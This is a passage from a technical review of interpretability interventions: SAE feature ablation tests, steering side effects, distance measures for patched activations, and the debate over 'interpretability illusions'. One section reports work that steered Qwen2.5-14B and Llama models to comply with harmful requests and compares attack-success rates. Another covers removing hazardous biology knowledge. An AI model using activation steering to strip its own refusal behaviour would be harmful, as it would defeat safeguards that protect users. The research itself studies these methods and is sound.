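The paper prints the formula with the sign reversed. If removing the "attorney" features lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 30 points and the other probes' by 2, attorneys contribute 28 points to the average. Setting features to zero is a demanding test because any relevant feature left in place can still help the probe classify correctly. Swapping or steering a few important features may change the output even if many others remain.

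The test is fast because it never runs the rest of the model. For the same reason, a clean result for the probes doesn't guarantee a clean change in behaviour, since a probe may use information that the model ignores. In one comparison, SAEs trained on a network with random weights scored higher than SAEs trained on the finished model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the probes started from lower accuracy on the random network, which makes scores from different models hard to compare.

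The second test measures how well dangerous biology knowledge can be removed. Karvonen and colleagues select 10 or 20 features that are often active on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these features is active, they set it to a large negative value, which is closer to steering than to ablation. They try 16 combinations of settings, discard any that reduce accuracy on unrelated questions to below 99%, and report the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology questions among the rest. They count only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options.

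The unrelated questions cover US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. In Goyal and Daumé's terms, this tests general specificity but not control specificity. An SAE could therefore score very well while also making the model forget harmless biology. The procedure also appears to choose the best of 16 settings using the final test questions, which would make the result somewhat optimistic. The outcome depends heavily on the SAE's position in the model. In a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for two Gemma models, those from the latest layer tested scored near zero at every size.

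### Features that match a concept but never activate

On a real model, nobody knows the true features, so a failed removal could be the fault of the SAE or of the researcher's idea of the concept. Bal avoided this uncertainty with a tiny artificial network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. It learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained one good SAE and one deliberately poor one on its activations, matched each of the 22 features to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, and removed the matches one at a time. The measure was

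ablation specificity = fall in the target's output / average absolute change in the other outputs

For the good SAE, the median was 168.8, so a typical removal changed the target about 169 times as much as it changed the average other output. For the poor SAE, the median was zero because 17 of its 22 matches were never active when the target feature was present, so setting them to zero changed nothing. Most of the 17 were poor matches, but one had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to its target, above the usual 0.90 threshold for counting a feature as found.

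Bal repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible procedure and got medians of 133.8 and 68.3. The poor SAE's median rose partly because this calculation included only matches above 0.90, and partly because the new training run produced a different SAE. The second experiment therefore supports a much smaller difference between good and poor SAEs than the first. It also produced more extreme failures. Two of the good SAE's matches never activated, even though their cosine similarities were above 0.999.

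This happens because the network sometimes stores two features on the same axis with opposite signs, and the SAE learns one feature for the whole axis. SAE features can't take negative values, so the learned feature activates only for the network feature on the positive side. Cosine matching usually ignores the sign and counts both network features as found.

Steering worked on these features even though ablation didn't. Forcing one of them on with its sign reversed changed the target output 310 times as much as it changed the average other output. A researcher who tested only ablation would have concluded that the feature's direction was irrelevant. Success with one kind of intervention is therefore poor evidence about whether the other will work.

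On GPT-2 small, removal was far less specific. Only 7 of Bal's 83 concepts had a match above a relaxed standard of 0.50. One of the seven never activated, and the median ablation specificity was 1.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34. So a typical removal changed the target little more than it changed the other concepts. Part of the problem may be the concept directions, because Bal had to estimate each one from eight positive and eight negative prompts.

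### Choosing features and checking the choice

Many researchers choose features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, using correlations, statistical tests or probes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that these methods can select the wrong features. One such method ranked the features of Gemma-2-9B for the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%, although this changed the activations much less. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, but their wider tests support the same conclusion.

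The alternative is to ask how sensitive the output is to the planned change. For removing a feature, the estimate is

predicted effect = −Σ fₜ(d·gₜ)

Here fₜ is the feature's value at token t, d is the feature's direction, and gₜ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation at token t. The gradient points in the direction where a small change to the activation raises the output fastest. One backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all tokens.

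Across four models, this estimate correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer in 91–97% of cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from probes were right in only 17–35% of those cases. They did worse than a coin flip largely because the probes read only the last token, and many of the features were active only on earlier ones. For those features the probes predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

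Gradients are reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's highest observed value, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most features. A large effect also isn't necessarily specific. Researchers could use the same calculation to estimate changes in outputs that should stay the same, which would help them reject features with obvious side effects.

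After removing a set of features, a researcher needs to know whether removing any similar set would have done the same damage. Hoang and colleagues tested this with four tasks, including copying a word from earlier in the prompt and applying made-up rules. For each task, they selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and removed them at the last token, adding back the reconstruction error. They then removed 20 control sets, each with the same number of other features that were active about as often and as strongly.

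The table shows the percentage of examples that Gemma-2-2B still answered correctly after removal, out of those it had answered correctly before. A TopK SAE allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. A ReLU SAE is the older standard type.

| SAE and task | Features removed | Selected features | Matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, finding the label for a set of words | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
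| Matryoshka, applying made-up rules | 20 | 17.9 | 92.1 |
| ReLU, applying made-up rules | 78 | 71.3 | 94.4 |
| ReLU, copying a word | 5 | 95.7 | 98.3 |

Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the average control set in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though the gap was small for copying with the ReLU SAE. General disturbance therefore can't explain most of the loss. But the controls don't show that the features serve only the tested task, which would require testing the model's other abilities. Several features appeared in the sets for more than one task, and Hoang and colleagues didn't measure what else the model lost.

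Even a well-controlled result may hold only for one trained SAE. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs from different random starting points on the same layer of an image model and paired features by the similarity of their directions. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner from the other SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output:

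error = Σ‖change₂ − change₁‖² / Σ‖change₁‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A pair would barely pass if removing the partner had exactly the same kind of effect at half the size.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No feature passed when Li paired it with one from an SAE whose directions had stayed random, so the test doesn't pass just any pair. Pairs with similar directions could still fail, because the two features could be active on different parts of an image. Comparing what the two features added to the activations at that layer correctly predicted whether they would pass for about 99% of pairs, without running the rest of the model.

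Splitting explains few of the failures. When Li replaced the single partner with a weighted combination of the second SAE's features, passes rose only slightly, for example from 1,790 to 1,852 of 2,560. The experiments used image models, so the percentages may well differ for language models. Repeating an important ablation with a second SAE is still a sensible check.

### From steering features to targeting their effects

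Researchers saw side effects when they first used SAE features to control language models. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias. Moderate steering left general abilities largely intact, but some features also affected kinds of bias that their descriptions didn't mention. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues strengthened refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, which made it more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on unrelated benchmarks. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that intervening on meaningful features in small models trained on artificial languages didn't have the intended effects.

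Later work helps to explain these results. The texts that activate a feature show what it detects, which can differ from what it does to the output. Its effect can also depend on the context. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the changes in the model's output scores for all tokens. Of the 10,632 features that were selected for changing a city's country and had enough data, only 25 consistently pushed the output in one direction. Of 239 features involved in copying and similar tasks, only 3 did. This makes sense for copying, where the same operation has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Because effects can vary with context, a side-effect test on one set of prompts may not predict what happens on others.

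Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found a different use for SAEs, which they call SAE-TS. They use the SAE to measure what a steering vector does to the model's writing. The model first writes many short texts with and without steering. The unsteered model then reads all of them, and the SAE records which features are active:

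effect = average feature values on steered texts − average feature values on unsteered texts

The result is a list of changes, one for each of 16,384 features, that includes side effects nobody thought to test for. For example, one feature of Gemma-2-2B is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years. A researcher who knew only which texts activate the feature might have expected more months. The list can be hard to interpret. In this example, the largest change was in a very common feature with no clear meaning.

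The method measures these effects for 50,000 steering vectors and fits a linear formula that predicts the effects of any new vector x:

predicted effect = xM + b

Column j of the matrix M, written Mⱼ, shows which direction most increases feature j. The term b is roughly the change that steering vectors cause on average, whatever their target. To strengthen feature j with fewer side effects, Chalnev and colleagues use

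s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The second term steers away from the common changes.

They compared this vector with a difference of means and with the SAE feature's own direction on nine goals, such as writing about weddings or expressing anger. A judge model rated how well each text met the goal and how coherent it was, and they multiplied the two ratings to get a score. At each method's best strength, the average score was 0.36 for SAE-TS, 0.22 for the difference of means and 0.13 for the feature's own direction. SAE-TS did best on seven of the nine goals. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, SAE-TS still had the highest average, but the difference of means sometimes scored higher.

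A good deal of SAE-TS's lead comes from one goal, writing about London, where it scored 0.54 and the other two methods scored below 0.05. Without London, SAE-TS still leads, with an average of about 0.34 against 0.24 and 0.14. The scores measure coherence in 32-token continuations of "I think", so they can't detect lost knowledge or weaker refusal. The SAE's list of effects covers more, but only changes that appear in the sampled texts and that the SAE has a feature for.

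## How far do interventions push activations outside their normal range, and does the distance predict damage?

Most of the tests described so far look for side effects in what a model writes or predicts. Researchers can also compare the activations that an intervention produces with those from ordinary runs. Common interventions tend to push activations outside the ordinary range. It is much less clear whether the distance predicts damage, because stronger interventions move activations further and do more harm, and few experiments separate these two effects.

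### Why swapping one number can leave the normal range

Grant and colleagues prove that patching can create an activation that no real run would produce, even though it uses only values from real runs. This can happen when patching combines values that never occur together. Suppose a model's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius r around the point c. The source activation is c + (r, 0), on the right-hand edge, and the target activation is c + (0, r), at the top. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the target gives c + (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further than the furthest ordinary activation.

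That is the worst case. If the source and target are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, a swap lands outside it only about 9% of the time. But a researcher who tries enough swaps will eventually produce a divergent representation.

The same is true of nearly every other shape. Swapping is always safe only if values that occur separately also occur together in every combination. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes meets this condition, and correlated quantities don't fill such a box.

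Some divergence from normal activations may be unavoidable when an intervention aims to change one thing and leave everything else alone. In the RAVEL test, an ideal swap makes the model locate Paris in Asia while still giving its language as French, and few ordinary texts would put a model in that state.

### How far three common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues measured the divergence caused by three methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added difference-of-means vectors that change which attribute the model pairs with which entity in a text, and separately replaced activations with an SAE's reconstructions. They also ran a version of DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. For every changed activation, they had an ordinary activation that the intervention should ideally have reproduced.

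The main measure was earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match the other set. If the ordinary activations are at 0 and 1 on a line and the changed ones are at 0 and 3, the point at 0 stays put and the point at 1 moves by 2, so the average distance is 1. Two samples of ordinary activations also differ a little, and the distance between them gives a baseline. All three methods produced distances above that baseline.

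The experiments used different tasks, layers and sample sizes, so they don't show which method diverges most. Which layers seem to diverge least also depends on the measure. In the difference-of-means experiment, the layers with the smallest earth mover's distance weren't always the ones where the two sets of activations looked most alike on a two-dimensional plot.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how far SAE reconstructions are from real activations using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance between reconstructions and real activations was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the corresponding distances were 6.91 and 2.60.

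### When the rest of the network ignores the change

Divergence from normal activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. Suppose one part of an activation records whether a quantity is low or high. A second part is 1 when the quantity is low and 3 when it is high, but later layers use only its sign. Copying the second part from a "low" run into a "high" run combines "high" with 1, which never happens naturally. The output stays the same because 1 and 3 are both positive.

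The odd combination could undermine a claim about what an intermediate layer computes, because that layer may respond to it even if the output doesn't change. The combination doesn't undermine a claim about which parts of the activation control the output.

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it triggers a hidden pathway or prepares a change in behaviour that appears only in some contexts. In their network with three ReLU units, described earlier, one of the two patched activations triggers a hidden pathway. When they moved that activation to the nearest mixture of ordinary class A activations, the network stopped outputting A. They took this to confirm that divergence had caused the original result.

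The check is less decisive than it seems, because patching moves both activations to the same point, halfway between the two ordinary class A activations. A mixture of ordinary activations isn't necessarily ordinary, and the network gives this one a score of exactly 0. The label A therefore disappears in both cases, including the one where the patch used a unit that ordinary class A inputs also activate.

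To show how a change can stay dormant, Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After the patch that uses the hidden pathway, classes A and B both score 0.25, and the network breaks the tie in favour of A. Class C scores the context number minus 0.5, compared with the context number minus 1 on ordinary inputs.

With a context number of 0, the patched network outputs A, as intended. With a context number of 0.9, it outputs C, which has the highest score at 0.4. No ordinary input would produce C in that context, because C's score would be −0.1. A researcher who tested only the first context would miss this error.

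Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every possible context, so Grant and colleagues propose a more practical check. The researcher finds the ordinary activations nearest to the patched one and the main directions in which they vary. The divergence is the part of the patched activation that those directions don't account for. The researcher then adds the divergence to many other ordinary activations and treats it as harmless if the output never changes by more than a small tolerance. The check can still miss a dormant change if none of those activations come from a context that triggers it.

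### Training a patch to stay close

A researcher can also train the intervention to produce more natural activations. DAS normally learns its rotation only from whether swaps produce the predicted output. Grant and colleagues add a second training goal. For each swap, they average ordinary activations that already have the values the swap should produce. With h′ for the patched activation and h* for this average, the extra loss is

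closeness loss = ½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*)

The first term of the loss penalises distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The researchers multiply this loss by a chosen weight and add it to the usual loss. On the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of this weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

They also tested a version that uses only the closeness loss, on a small artificial network with ten classes and two meaningful dimensions. The earth mover's distance along those dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Accuracy was almost the same, at 99.9% and 99.7%.

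The distance also predicted how well a learned rotation worked on new classes. Across 30 training runs, it explained 73% of the variance in accuracy, and each extra 0.01 of distance was associated with a drop of about 0.3 percentage points. But the runs used three different combinations of training goals, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between them. The accuracy also measures only how well the swap worked, not damage to the network's other abilities. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

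### What different distances detect

A distance measure has to consider combinations of values, because an activation can be abnormal even when each of its numbers is ordinary. Suppose a layer computes h₁ − h₂ + h₃/2 + h₄/2, and h₁ and h₂ are equal on every ordinary input, so together they never affect the result. Copying h₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1). This changes the result from 1 to −1, the same result as the activation h₂ was copied from. Each number in the patched activation is ordinary, but h₁ = 1 never occurs with h₂ = 3 on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues, who constructed this example, think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks.

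Distance measures can disagree about how far an activation is from normal. Suppose ordinary activations are spread evenly around a ring of radius 10, and an intervention produces a point at its centre. The point's distance from the mean activation is 0, but its nearest-neighbour distance (the distance to the closest ordinary activation) is 10.

A distance based on local principal components finds the directions in which nearby ordinary activations vary, then measures only the part of the gap outside those directions. Near any point on the ring, activations vary along the ring, and the direction to the centre is at right angles to the ring, so this distance is also about 10. But the method can miss large departures. For example, if ordinary activations form a straight line segment, a point far beyond its end still lies along the local direction and gets a distance of zero.

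Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the mean, adjusted for how much ordinary activations vary in each direction:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ))

Here μ is the mean and S the covariance matrix. In one dimension, Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. It detects broken correlations well, such as the one in (1, 3, 1, 1). If h₁ and h₂ are almost always equal, a gap of 2 between them is many standard deviations. But it fails on the ring because the mean is at the centre, so the centre has a distance of zero even though no ordinary activation is near it.

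Earth mover's distance compares whole sets of activations, so it can detect a loss of variety. If an intervention turned every activation into the same ordinary one, each would have a nearest-neighbour distance of zero, but the earth mover's distance would be large. Because earth mover's distance gives one figure for the whole set, it can't identify which patches went wrong.

### Why a fixed cut-off fails

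Researchers want a threshold that separates normal activations from divergent ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score replies so that a language model can learn from the scores. One of its tools flags patched activations that have a large Mahalanobis distance from normal ones. The threshold for a large distance depends on the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 for the activations of the two models in the study.

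A cut-off of two standard deviations is reasonable for a single normally distributed number, since only about 5% of values lie further from the mean. In d dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a draw from a Gaussian is the sum of d squared standard normal numbers. Each averages 1, so the sum averages d and the distance is about √d. A cut-off of 2 would wrongly flag 14% of draws in two dimensions and 95% in ten. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical distance is 64 and nearly all draws lie between 62 and 66, so the cut-off would flag every activation, including unmodified ones.

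Real activations aren't Gaussian, so setting the cut-off from data is safer. A researcher can compute the distances of ordinary activations that weren't used to estimate μ and S, then flag only patches beyond, say, the 99th percentile of those distances.

Even a well-chosen cut-off can miss a large change in a single direction. In the Gaussian example, moving an activation by five standard deviations along one direction raises its typical distance from 64 to √(4,096 + 25), or about 64.2. This is well within the normal variation. A move of 20 standard deviations would raise it to about 67, which would stand out.

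It therefore helps to measure the change along the edited direction separately. Shih and colleagues did something similar when they compared the length of their steering vectors with the typical difference between runs.

Estimating the covariance matrix also takes many examples. Nadaf tested each reward model on about 695 pairs of replies. One activation per reply would give 1,390 activations for 4,096 dimensions, too few for the matrix to have an inverse. Adding a small amount of variance in every direction makes it invertible, but the distances then depend heavily on the amount added.

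The library classifies a distant patch as harmless if it has a small effect and pernicious if it has a large one. This rule is a poor guide to whether the result is trustworthy, because a successful patch is supposed to have a large effect, and a dormant change has no effect in the context tested.

### A cost for disturbing other features

A change can also do harm within the ordinary range if it alters features that the model relies on. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a formula for this. Let h be the original activation, x the steered one and f the direction of some feature other than the target. Steering changes the reading along f by fᵀ(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all such features gives

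E[(fᵀ(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ E[ffᵀ] (x − h) = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

The change x − h is the same for every feature, so it can move outside the average, leaving inside it the matrix Σ = E[ffᵀ], which describes how the features are spread over the possible directions. If Σ is diag(4, 1), the result is 4 for a step of length 1 along the first axis and 1 for an equal step along the second. Nguyen and colleagues call this result collateral damage, but "collateral cost" is a clearer name because the quantity measures a change in the activation, not a loss of ability.

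They don't have a full list of features, so they replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text, after scaling every activation to length 1. This version penalizes a step more in directions where ordinary activations tend to be large, including the direction of the mean activation, even if activations hardly vary along it.

The collateral cost therefore measures something quite different from Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse covariance matrix. Suppose the mean is zero and the matrix is again diag(4, 1). The step along the first axis has the higher collateral cost, 4 compared with 1, but its squared Mahalanobis length is only 1/4, compared with 1 for the other step. A step in a high-variance direction changes something the model uses a lot but is likely to stay within the ordinary range. A low collateral cost is not evidence that an activation is natural, because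 a step in a low-variance direction has a low cost but is more likely to leave that range, where it could trigger a hidden pathway.

### Does the cost predict damage?

Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests, using ordinary vector addition and their own method, COAST, at many strengths. They compared the cost with the model's accuracy on six benchmarks, including 100-question versions of MMLU and GSM8K. The correlation between cost and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark.

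Steering strength could explain most of this. When steering adds αv, the change x − h is αv and the cost is

(αv)ᵀΣ(αv) = α² vᵀΣv

For a fixed vector, doubling the strength quadruples both the cost and the squared length of the change, α²‖v‖², whatever the matrix Σ contains. Among the results for vector addition, the squared length would therefore correlate with accuracy just as well as the cost does. This makes the high correlation weak evidence that Σ identifies which directions are harmful to change.

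A better test would compare changes of the same strength but different costs. COAST nearly allows this comparison. It keeps the activation's length fixed, sets its cosine similarity with the steering direction to a chosen value, and searches for the lowest-cost activation that meets both conditions. Slerp, an older method, meets the same conditions by rotating the activation straight towards or away from the steering direction, without considering the cost.

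The table shows averages over all steering strengths, in percent. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the steered model answers.

| Model | Attack success, Slerp | Attack success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

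Accuracy differs between COAST and Slerp by at most about a third of a point, and COAST isn't always higher. Accounting for the cost made almost no difference to the damage. But COAST started from Slerp's output and took only one optimisation step, so the two methods may have produced very similar activations, and the result doesn't prove that the cost is useless.

COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than vector addition's at the same attack success. Slerp performs almost as well as COAST, so most of this advantage probably comes from what they share. Both keep the activation's length fixed, and in these experiments, unlike vector addition, both also limited the size of the change. The activation's cosine similarity with the steering direction could shrink or change sign, but its magnitude could not exceed the original.

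A second study also links damage to leaving the ordinary range without separating distance from strength. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the total probability that a model gives to two suitable answers, one that shows the target trait and one that shows its opposite. This probability should stay high if steering changes only the model's preference between them. It was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. The researchers explain the fall with a factor that shrinks as activations leave the ordinary range:

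validity = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m is the steering strength, m₀ is the strength at which validity is highest, and L and p set how quickly validity falls. The resulting curves typically explained more than 97% of the variance in the log-odds of a suitable answer. But the formula's input is the strength, not a measured distance from ordinary activations. Each curve also has eight adjustable numbers (separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths, plus two other constants), so it could fit almost any smooth hump. The good fit confirms that damage grows predictably with strength, but the same curve could have other explanations.

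### Moving steered activations back towards normal

If leaving the normal range causes damage, moving steered activations back towards it should reduce the damage, even when the intended effect stays equally strong. Luo and colleagues tested this with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use to turn random noise into pictures. They trained it on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, so it learned to turn noise into realistic activations.

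The correction mixes a steered activation half and half with random noise, and the diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. The result keeps much of the steered activation's content, and the model fills in the rest based on what it has learned about real activations.

They applied the correction to 500 SAE features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had a judge model rate the output. At the same level of fluency, the corrected output generally showed the intended concept more strongly. For example, when they steered towards scientific testing methods, the uncorrected model kept repeating "the determination of the method", while the corrected model recommended "following the National Association of Official Testing Methods". The second phrase is fluent, but a fluency score doesn't measure whether such an association exists.

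The correction also improved steering towards three personality traits. For an "evil" persona, uncorrected steering at strength 2 and corrected steering at strength 3 had the same fluency score. In a separate experiment on positive sentiment, the correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than a typical activation, where one would expect steering to push activations furthest from their normal range. Diffusion models trained with more compute gave better results.

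These experiments are better evidence than a correlation with intervention strength, because they varied how natural the activations were and compared results at equal efficacy. They suggest that leaving the normal range causes some of the loss of fluency, but they don't show whether the correction also protects factual knowledge or refusal.

The correction also has side effects. Applying it to unsteered activations in the 8-billion-parameter base model raised the loss by 0.051 (about 5% higher perplexity), compared with 0.198 (about 22%) for an SAE's reconstruction. The diffusion model also processes each token's activation separately, so an activation it makes realistic in isolation may still not fit the rest of the text.

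### Following the shape of ordinary activations

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, choose a path that stays close to ordinary activations throughout, so no correction is needed. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each answer. The averages for the seven days form a ring. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages, and did the same for months, letters and ages.

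They then moved the activation from the average for one answer to the average for another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. A straight line between two days cuts across the ring. If the ring were a perfect circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would lie less than a quarter of the radius from the centre.

The model's answer changed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday along the curve, but along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single valid answer.

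To measure this, the researchers also fitted a curve through the model's ordinary output distributions. They compared a steered distribution p with a distribution q on that curve using the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when p and q are identical. The table shows the distance to the nearest point on the curve, accumulated over the whole path.

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
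|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the outputs along the straight line were 2.8 times as far from ordinary outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of ordinary outputs, without requiring those activations to be natural. These paths followed the curve of ordinary activations better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the fit (R²) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The fit was weakest for ages, at 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line. The search used only the 32 directions in which ordinary activations vary most, so it couldn't have found solutions far outside them.

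Staying close to ordinary activations also reduced an off-target effect in a two-dimensional task. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, and the model learned the layout from a long random walk between neighbouring squares. Steering along the fitted surface could change the vertical position with little effect on the horizontal one, or the reverse, while straight-line steering again made the position jump.

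These tests measure how natural the answers are on small, orderly tasks, not whether the model keeps its general abilities. The two paths start and end at the same activations, so the curve has no advantage when the goal is only to change the answer from Monday to Thursday. It matters for intermediate settings, such as making a model slightly more formal. To fit a curve for formality, a researcher would first need examples at many levels of formality.

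## Can an intervention give the right answer through the wrong mechanism?

An intervention can produce the answer a hypothesis predicts through a mechanism the model never uses on ordinary inputs. How this happens is clear in small networks, but researchers disagree about what it means for real language models. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately built such mechanisms into language models to check which successful interventions depended on them.

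### A patch that works through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network that copies its input. From an input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then the output:

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit, h₁, has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, would affect the output but is zero on every input. So the network passes x to the output through h₃ alone.

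Patching along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves h₃ unchanged. If the target run has x = 1 and the source run has x′ = 5, their hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their projections onto v differ by 4/√2, and adding that much of v to the target gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which equals the source input. For any pair of inputs, the patched values are ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is x′.

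Patching along v picks up a difference in h₁, which affects nothing, and transfers it to h₂, which is normally constant. Makelov and colleagues call the h₁ direction causally disconnected and the h₂ direction dormant. A researcher who found v with DAS would see perfect interchange intervention accuracy and might wrongly conclude that the network keeps x in its first two units.

Ablating v turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is 0 for every input, just as it would be if v carried the signal. Ablation therefore doesn't reveal the problem, but copying both units together does, because the hidden values become (x′, 0, x) and the output stays at x.

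### The same pattern in GPT-2

MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so its output weights must map at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in prompts that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the prompt ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

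DAS still found a direction in that MLP that appeared to carry the position signal. The table shows how much several patches reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name.

| What the researchers patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
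| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual stream direction behaves as a real signal should. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the two names. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so the researchers treated a residual stream direction as disconnected if it doesn't affect the three most important later heads.

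Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on names, objects and sentence templates that DAS had not seen in training, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. They expect similar directions to exist in almost any MLP layer between two components that exchange information through the residual stream.

They found the same pattern in factual recall, where patching one direction in an MLP of the larger GPT-2 XL made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that, over a range of layers, an edit by ROME is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction of the MLP's activations. That intervention had almost no effect when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. This helps explain an earlier finding that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

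### Is it an illusion?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls such results "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers, but regard them as an ordinary fact about geometry. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and those directions need not be perpendicular to the ones that later weights ignore, so even a direction that the network uses can have a disconnected part.

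In their example, the toy network, the direction that carries x is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching with that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the network's true mechanism looks like an illusion by this test.

The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, so 40% of its effect remains and it looks better than the true one. But these figures depend on the length of the part that remains. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and after rescaling to that length, both directions keep their full effect. The toy network has only one output, so only one direction affects that output, and removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves that one. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions here. It can be more informative in GPT-2,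 where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the network has another valid description, which replaces h₁ and h₂ with their scaled sum and difference, (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₂ − h₁)/√2. In this description, the network computes x − x + x, so two copies of the input cancel and a third passes through. The patch changes one of the cancelling copies, which is as real as h₃.

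Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically possible but doubt that it happens in real models, since strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. Their best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that finding such a direction tells us little about what the MLP has learned.

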